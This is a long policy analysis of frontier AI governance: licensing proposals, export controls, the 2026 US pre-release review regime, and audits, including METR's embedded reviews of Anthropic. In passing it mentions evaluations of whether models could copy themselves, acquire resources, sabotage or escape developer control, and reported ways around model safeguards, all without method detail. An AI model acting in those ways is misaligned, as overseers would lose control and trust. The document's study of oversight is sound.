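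Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, praising the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. A company's size is a fair guide to whether it can afford an audit and how many people its mistakes might affect, but a worse guide to whether its model is dangerous. A small company with an efficient method could fall below both the compute threshold and the spending tests, while the European Commission could still designate its model based on its capabilities.

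The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to amend the law to cover cheaper models if they became dangerous.

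## Licences to train or release models

Licensing is the easiest omission from the voluntary commitments to explain, because a company cannot license itself. Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI models, but since June 2026 the US government has controlled the release of some models, partly through powers meant for exports.

### How a licence would work

Anderljung and colleagues described two stages at which a government could require a licence. For a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a new model met safety standards before making it widely available, and keep meeting those standards afterwards. Drug companies similarly cannot sell a drug until they have properly tested it.

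A development licence would apply before training, because a model may have large effects before its official launch. Thieves can steal it, staff can leak it, and developers try out unfinished models on paid workers and use them inside the company. Some developers may never release a model and instead sell what it helps them invent. To get a development licence, a company might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

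Governments less often require approval at the development stage, but the United States does so for experimental aircraft and certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer these pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

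The pathogen rules are a better precedent for AI than drug approval, because a drug regulator judges a product for a stated use and a general-purpose model has no single use. The pathogen rules apply to a dangerous organism whatever its owner plans to do with it. But they depend on a list of known organisms, and no regulator could draw up a similar list of dangerous AI models in advance, because developers often learn what a model can do only by training it.

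The government could license each training run or release separately, or it could license the company. A company licence would be more like a banking licence, which lets a firm operate until the supervisor withdraws it. This would suit developers that update their models often, because officials would not have to decide which updates needed a new application. But officials would have less control over any particular model, and they might hesitate to shut down a company that millions of people relied on.

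Anderljung and colleagues doubted that the models of 2023 were dangerous enough to justify licences, so their paper better supports preparing a licensing system than introducing one that year.

### Support in 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known proposal at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He suggested a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, but said new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source developers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

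Microsoft published its blueprint, *Governing AI*, nine days later. It proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to obtain licences, notify the government of large training runs, and test their models extensively before release. The data centres running these models would also need licences, as a second safeguard. Microsoft was both a developer and one of the largest owners of data centres, so it would have needed both kinds of licence, though it could have afforded them more easily than most companies.

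Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organisation RAND, supported licensing for national security reasons. In testimony quoted by Anderljung and colleagues, he said the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, including with America's competitors, and should require guarantees of security before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues also cited two American polls about a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Support among respondents was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023.

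The most detailed political proposal came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. On 8 September 2023 they published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit developers, who would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

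Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing at a hearing on 12 September, the same day the White House announced its second group of signatories. Companies were discussing licences with Congress while making promises to the White House that did not mention licensing. This fits the view that officials and companies saw licensing as a matter for legislation.

### Objections and replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. It would work only if every capable developer complied, and the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling. Catching unlicensed developers would eventually require very intrusive surveillance. Licensing would also leave the public relying on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could affect a vast number of products. They thought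 governments should instead strengthen the defences of systems that people might use AI to attack.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was more worried about the concentration of power. In his July 2023 essay, he argued that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He therefore expected a strict licensing system to reserve the full abilities of the best models for a few companies and governments and leave everyone else with a restricted version. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and keep development open. Anderljung and colleagues had consulted him and thanked him for his feedback.

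Open-source developers would find it very hard to comply with any licence whose conditions continue after release. Once they have published a model's weights, other people have copies, so they cannot monitor users, add restrictions or withdraw the model if a regulator asks, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. In an open letter that Mozilla organised just before the Bletchley summit, supporters of open AI, including Yann LeCun of Meta, warned that the wrong regulation could concentrate power and harm competition.

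Anderljung and colleagues shared the worry about concentration and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. To keep the industry from capturing the regulator, they proposed involving many interest groups in writing the rules, drawing on independent experts, rotating officials between roles and making them wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. These measures would help keep officials independent but would do less about the concentration Narayanan and Kapoor feared, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models even without a licence.

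Supporters can answer doubts about enforcement by noting that the largest training runs are hard to hide, but this does not help with developers that later reproduce a dangerous capability with less compute or in another country. Howard's alternative, regulating how people use AI, does little about stolen models or about a developer that uses a dangerous model only in-house.

A licensing requirement could also conflict with the American right to free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption code, although the court later withdrew the decision. If judges regarded models or their outputs as speech, a licensing law would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and a right to appeal in court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

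Clear criteria are hard to write for a technology that regulators do not yet understand well. Schuett and colleagues, in their 2024 chapter on frontier regulation, therefore recommended starting with broad principles and closely overseeing how companies followed them. They thought regulators were better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. That may be sensible for general oversight, but a licence that depended on a principle such as "systems should be safe" would give officials the kind of discretion that courts distrust.

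### A promise to wait for government tests

A company could have promised something close to a licence by agreeing to give a government testing body access to each new frontier model and to delay release until the testers had finished and raised no objection. It would still have been free to break the promise, but if it kept it, an objection would have stopped a dangerous release just as a refused licence would.

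In July 2023 neither the American nor the British government had an AI safety institute that could test models. Both announced one that November, so by the Seoul summit in May 2024 companies could have promised to wait for the institutes' results before releasing a model, but they promised only to follow their own assessments. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not let the institute veto a release.

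In 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let the US government review its models before release. Dent (2026) reported on 5 June, in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, that the company would comply with a voluntary executive order President Trump had signed that week. Voluntary commitments could evidently have included pre-release review, at least once the government had the staff to carry it out.

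Companies have been less consistent about accepting a binding version. In May 2025, almost two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His reversal supports the suspicion that some companies endorsed licensing in 2023 because it was unlikely to happen soon. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June 2026, after the government had restricted two of its models, that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

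### China's filing rule

China introduced a form of approval before release weeks after the first White House commitments. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch. Baidu and Zhipu were among the first companies to launch services under the rules, at the end of August. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments the following year. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

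Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies need to test their services with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy, and material that threatens state power or national unity.

The Chinese system shows that a government can set a pass mark and process hundreds of applications. But its test mainly concerns the content of a model's answers, which officials can judge by reading a sample. Officials would find it much harder to establish that a model could neither help someone build a weapon nor evade its developer's control. The rules also exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, so companies do not need a licence to train a model.

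### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that stopped short of their earlier framework. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

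The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. A developer must take part in the programme, which gives it a formal report on the risks, but the bill does not prevent the developer from releasing a model that does badly in the tests. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so the department might be able to delay a release by continuing to request information.

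Licensing appears only as a possible later step. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The two senators who had proposed licensing in 2023 thus decided two years later to gather evidence first. This somewhat supports the view that licensing was not ready, though they may also have thought that a testing bill had a better chance of passing. The bill still looks unlikely to pass, since its latest action, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, was referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

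### Export licences for chips and weights

When the companies made their first commitments in 2023, the United States already required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, under rules the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the system to most of the world through the AI diffusion rule. The rule would have given eighteen close allies largely free access to chips, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the strictest controls on China and other countries under arms embargoes.

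The diffusion rule would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allied countries. It was the first American rule to require a licence specifically for model weights. It did not cover open-weight models. Export law generally does not apply to software that anyone can download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, described several possible replacements. These included one strict licensing system for the whole world, or new controls only for places where smuggling was common, such as parts of Southeast Asia.

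A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). This treats remote access to a chip more like possession of it.

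Export law could support these licences mainly because Congress had already passed it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. No comparable statute covers the release of AI models within the United States. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that courts would quickly block a permit scheme for models unless the administration could point to an existing law or get Congress to pass a new one.

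Export licences are also easier to decide on, because officials determine who may receive a product and where, without having to define a safe model. Chips are easier to control than software, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and buyers cannot copy them. The politics are simpler too, since the restrictions fall on foreign buyers, especially Chinese ones, although American manufacturers lose sales.

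Export licences are a poor substitute for safety licences. Requiring export licences for chips can slow a Chinese laboratory's training, but it does not stop an American company from training a dangerous model on chips it already owns. Requiring them for model weights would still let the company offer that model to every American.

### Government review in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software security flaws. Trump then considered an executive order with a 90-day government review, but withdrew it and on 2 June signed one with a shorter review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, helped persuade Trump to delay the order, then dropped his opposition after the review was shortened.

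The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

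Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed an export restriction that required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Anthropic could apparently find no reliable way to exclude only foreign nationals.

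The government did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently alerted them. The government issued the directive before its new tests could have been ready. Anthropic had a newer Fable model on the market by November.

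OpenAI's next release showed how the two approaches could work together. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that news of a "green light" for a broad launch came on 8 July. The centre, a liberal think tank, argued that companies could hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

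Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary licensing or preapproval system in practice. OpenAI agreed to government review a week before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain that decision. That fear is a much more plausible reason why OpenAI later agreed to limit a launch it had planned to open to everyone.

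This arrangement gives the government much of the power of a licensing authority without the protections of a licensing law. It has no public standard for approval and no clear procedure for appeal. The Brennan Center pointed out that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the company still disagree. Under the order, the company could release the model, but it would risk retaliation. The centre also noted that only Congress can establish and fund an independent body to test and possibly license models.

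Some of the objections from 2023 now look stronger. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published its review framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen it while open-source developers were largely left out. Developers cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, so secrecy favours the established companies even if officials treat everyone fairly. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

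The Center for American Progress also worried that a president could abuse the power for political ends, by letting a favoured company launch its model while holding back a rival's, or by giving one party early access before an election. It did not claim that this had happened, and it accepted that the restrictions on Anthropic's models might have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract, and the directive was secret, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the restrictions were a security decision or a reprisal.

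Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. This is the 2023 enforcement problem on an international scale, since a US agency cannot delay a Chinese model. The harm depends on how close Chinese models are to American ones and how long reviews last, with a 30-day delay mattering much less than an indefinite one.

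Britain has not made its reviews compulsory, and its AI Security Institute still tests models before release by agreement with the companies.

### Proposals for a licensing law

By the summer of 2026 the debate had moved from whether the American government should review models to how. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a regulator like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government agency, but it would be especially exposed to capture because the companies it regulated would probably fund it and help run it.

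*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress at the start of December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws.

Of the three, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent evaluators but sets no binding federal safety standards.

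The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they were released or used internally. The models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities. In this respect the draft is closer to the development licence of 2023 than the MONITOR Act is, though it does not require a permit for every release. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three but noted that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

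Licensing would probably have been difficult to introduce in 2023 even if Congress had been willing. All three proposals rely on evaluators and testing methods that barely existed then, and the SAFE AI Act leaves the regulator to write the standards a model would have to meet.

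## Mandatory independent audits

Companies can commission audits without a law requiring them, but the 2023 signatories promised only red-teaming with some outside help, which is much less demanding than an audit.

### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

People often call any outside examination of an AI model an audit, but the examiners may do different jobs. External red-teamers look for flaws, which are useful to know about even if their frequency is unknown. Outside evaluators measure what a model can do, such as how much it helps a novice plan a cyberattack. Auditors check compliance with a stated standard.

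| | External red-teaming | Outside evaluation of a model | Audit of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | Usually the developer, sometimes a government | The company, unless the law limits its choice to approved auditors |
| Access | The model, often in an unfinished version | The model, ideally including versions without safeguards | Records, staff and internal systems |
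| Who sees the result | The developer, which decides what to publish | The developer and the evaluator, and others if their agreement allows it | The company's board, and a regulator or the public if the rules say so |
| What follows from failure | The developer decides whether to fix the flaw | The developer decides, unless a law or its own policy ties its hands | A finding of non-compliance, which can lead to a penalty or a lost certificate |

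A company can do well on one kind of assessment and badly on another. An auditor might find that it followed every procedure in its safety framework, even though those procedures missed a dangerous capability. Red-teamers might find nothing wrong with a model whose weights are stored on a poorly secured server.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI invited more than 50 experts to red-team the model and let an outside evaluator, ARC Evals (now METR), test whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and did not test the final version. Neither exercise was an audit, because OpenAI did not have to meet an outside standard or delay the release if the testers found problems.

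### The proposals of 2023

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed audits at three levels. A governance audit would examine the company that builds a model, including how it manages risk and who is responsible for what. A model audit would test the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit would examine a product built on the model, such as a tool that screens job applicants, and how it affects the people who use it or are subject to its decisions.

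The researchers thought that no level would be enough alone. A governance audit reveals little about what a particular model can do, and model auditors cannot anticipate everything that customers will build. An application audit can catch those uses, but the product's maker may be unable to fix a flaw in the underlying model. Auditors would therefore pass their findings from one level to the next, with model auditors, for example, recording the limitations that application auditors needed to check. The researchers acknowledged that auditors still lacked good ways to measure some of the qualities they were supposed to check, and that nobody had settled which institutions should do the work.

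In the GovAI expert survey of spring 2023, where 98% supported audits of models before release, support for governance audits was a little lower, at 87%, according to Anderljung and colleagues. They set out conditions for outside scrutiny of either kind:

- Examiners need enough experience with the latest models to draw out abilities that a routine test would miss.
- They need enough access to test a model as its users will encounter it, including the features around it.
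- They need money, information and time in proportion to the risk, because a shallow audit can give false assurance.
- The results should go to the public or to a regulator, with exceptions for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- Examiners should be able to assess updates quickly, before a developer applies them to a model already in use.

The researchers cited the precedent of finance and construction, where regulations require companies to open their work to external auditors and large projects cannot go ahead without the auditors' approval.

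### From audits to "as appropriate"

The companies that signed the White House commitments met the condition on publication reasonably well by promising to publish the results of adversarial testing with each significant new model within scope. But they did not promise their "independent domain experts" any particular access or amount of time. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In September the White House (2023) described the testing as "carried out in part by independent experts", so a company could do most of it in-house and still comply.

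The UK government's October 2023 menu was much closer to what the researchers wanted, and more specific in places. The government suggested that companies give outside evaluators sufficient time, let them fine-tune a model securely, and show them versions without safety mitigations. Evaluators would also see related models of different sizes, so they could forecast how abilities would grow, and could discuss their results with some restrictions. Companies would structure the relationship to minimise conflicts of interest.

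The government included independent audits in the menu although it called the third-party audit market "currently nascent". It expected the market to grow as more organisations adopted the practice.

The commitments made at the Seoul summit left out most of this detail. The UK and Republic of Korea governments obtained a promise that companies' risk assessments "should also consider" the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The evaluators could be independent third parties, a company's home government or other bodies that government approved of, but the commitments gave none of them a right to time, access or publication.

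### Audit clauses in later laws

California's SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in January 2026, to check whether it was complying with the bill. The auditor would have written a report listing any failures to comply, assessing the developer's internal controls and recommending improvements. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

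This was an audit in the strict sense, because the bill itself set the standard. The company would still have chosen and paid its auditor. A state agency had until January 2027 to write binding rules on auditors' independence and methods, so the first audits could have taken place before those rules existed. The clause never took effect because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

A July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill in September. Under the final law, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must report how far it involved outside evaluators. A company that used none could report that, much as it could under the Seoul commitments. But California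 can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about the risks, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

New York followed a similar path. An early draft of the RAISE Act required an annual independent audit, and the final act does not.

The European Union kept outside evaluation, with exemptions. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this in two cases:

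- The model is similar to, and at least as safe as, another model that has already gone through the process.
- The company has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The exemption for failed searches lets a company lawfully proceed without an evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one. This is defensible while evaluators are scarce, since a strict rule could let a few busy evaluators hold up every release in Europe. But the exemption also weakens a company's incentive to help the market grow, and a company may qualify for it because the poor terms it offers put off qualified evaluators.

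The code mainly covers model evaluations and leaves companies much more discretion over outside checks of their internal processes. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

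Some American proposals would have governments approve the auditors and leave the auditing to private organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of "Frontier AI Regulation", and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, and could hire specialists and update their methods faster than a government agency could.

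California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied part of this plan. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and could have withdrawn approval from a body that was too lax. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

If companies choose and pay their own certifiers, lenient certifiers may win more customers, as critics said of credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal therefore depends on a regulator that can recognise poor work, which requires much of the expertise that private certification was meant to supply.

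Congress now has several bills with compulsory outside checks before it, including the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of large developers' compliance.

### Missing auditors or unwilling companies

Since the need for legislation cannot explain the missing promise, two possibilities remain: audits were not ready, or companies did not want them.

There is a fairly strong case that auditors were not ready to certify models as safe. In 2023 there was no accepted test for whether a model could escape its developer's control, so auditors had no standard to certify against. The few specialist evaluators were small, and established accounting firms would have had to learn the subject.

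New York City's experience shows that mandatory audits can go wrong even with a narrow standard. On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the first White House announcement, the city began enforcing a law that requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Auditors make a simple comparison of how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers had considerable freedom to decide whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

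Auditors can check whether a company has kept its promises without a scientific test of safety. They could have checked the White House promises on model weights, insider threats and public reports by reading records, interviewing staff and inspecting systems. After the Seoul summit, they could have used each company's own safety framework as the standard.

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit. In a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to having an outside party review, roughly once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Auditing had not changed much since May, so other companies could probably have made the same promise at the summit.

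In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets general requirements for how organisations manage AI. Outside bodies can certify compliance, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that its models are safe or its risk thresholds sensible. Before the Seoul summit, companies could have promised to be audited against this standard, though the commitment would have been modest.

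Governments can also require audits before the auditing profession is ready. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit of how they handle risks such as illegal content. The platforms published the first reports in late 2024, when auditors had very little experience of such work. The early reports may be poor, but the requirement has created demand for auditors and given regulators reports they can criticise.

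The evidence of company resistance is less direct. Audits were one of many duties in SB 1047, so opposition to the bill does not show what companies thought of audits. The cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more suggestive, because lawmakers kept the safety frameworks in both bills but removed the requirement that an auditor check them. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have spared companies both duplicate work and a separate state check on their procedures.

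Companies have understandable reasons to avoid audits. An auditor sees trade secrets, and a critical report may help someone sue the company. These reasons apply much less to red-teaming, where the company controls the questions and the results. This difference is consistent with companies accepting red-teaming but not mandatory audits.

Companies could not promise rigorous safety certification in 2023 because auditing methods were not ready. They also did not promise even a simple check of whether they were keeping their commitments, and reluctance is the likelier reason for that.

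### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By 2026, companies had become much more willing to let outsiders assess them. According to its home page, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Its reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what voluntary scrutiny of a whole company can achieve.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the company was withholding from the public. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

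In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that automated research would dangerously speed up AI development. METR thought that one piece of evidence, an internal survey on the use of Anthropic's models, showed little because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

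METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, went deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

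METR said publicly that it had received "unprecedented access to internal data", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR worked from Anthropic's records and explanations from Anthropic's researchers.

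METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's main index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of the figure.

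METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent editing because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

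The access let METR reach a conclusion that outsiders could not have reached alone, that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In that report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and describing a figure above two as plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

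This finding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was not obliged to respond to it.

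METR's work falls between an evaluation and an audit by the tests in the table above. METR examined Anthropic more than its models, and judged the risk report against Anthropic's own threshold. But Anthropic invited METR, controlled what the public could see and faced no penalty for an unfavourable finding.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

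METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are fair evidence against the suggestion that METR would simply approve what it was shown. The concern about authority remains, because even a completely honest evaluator may lose its access after an awkward report, and it may become more cautious if it knows this.

Anthropic has since extended the arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend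 on it financially. That rule may be hard to apply strictly, because Accenture had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

### Toward a standard for frontier audits

The accord that Anthropic and five other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 extended a weaker version of this promise to those five. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's controls are working and report to a committee of independent directors, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The promise goes beyond the White House text of 2023 because the outsider checks the company's controls as well as testing its models. But the report need not go to the public or a regulator, and the companies have yet to agree on the standards they said they would develop together. Dario Amodei, who signed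 for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The most developed proposal for such a standard, *Frontier AI Auditing*, came out in January 2026. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", wrote it with colleagues. He also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to unpublished information.

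Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" so readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserved. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely a good deal on what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The researchers recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second level as an early goal for the most advanced of them.

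A scale like this would make loose promises easier to compare. Under the accord, a company could meet its pledge of outside evaluation with either a week of interviews or a year of embedded inspectors. If companies had to state the assurance level, customers, insurers and regulators could see the difference. However, the levels describe how thorough an audit was and do not set how safe a model must be.

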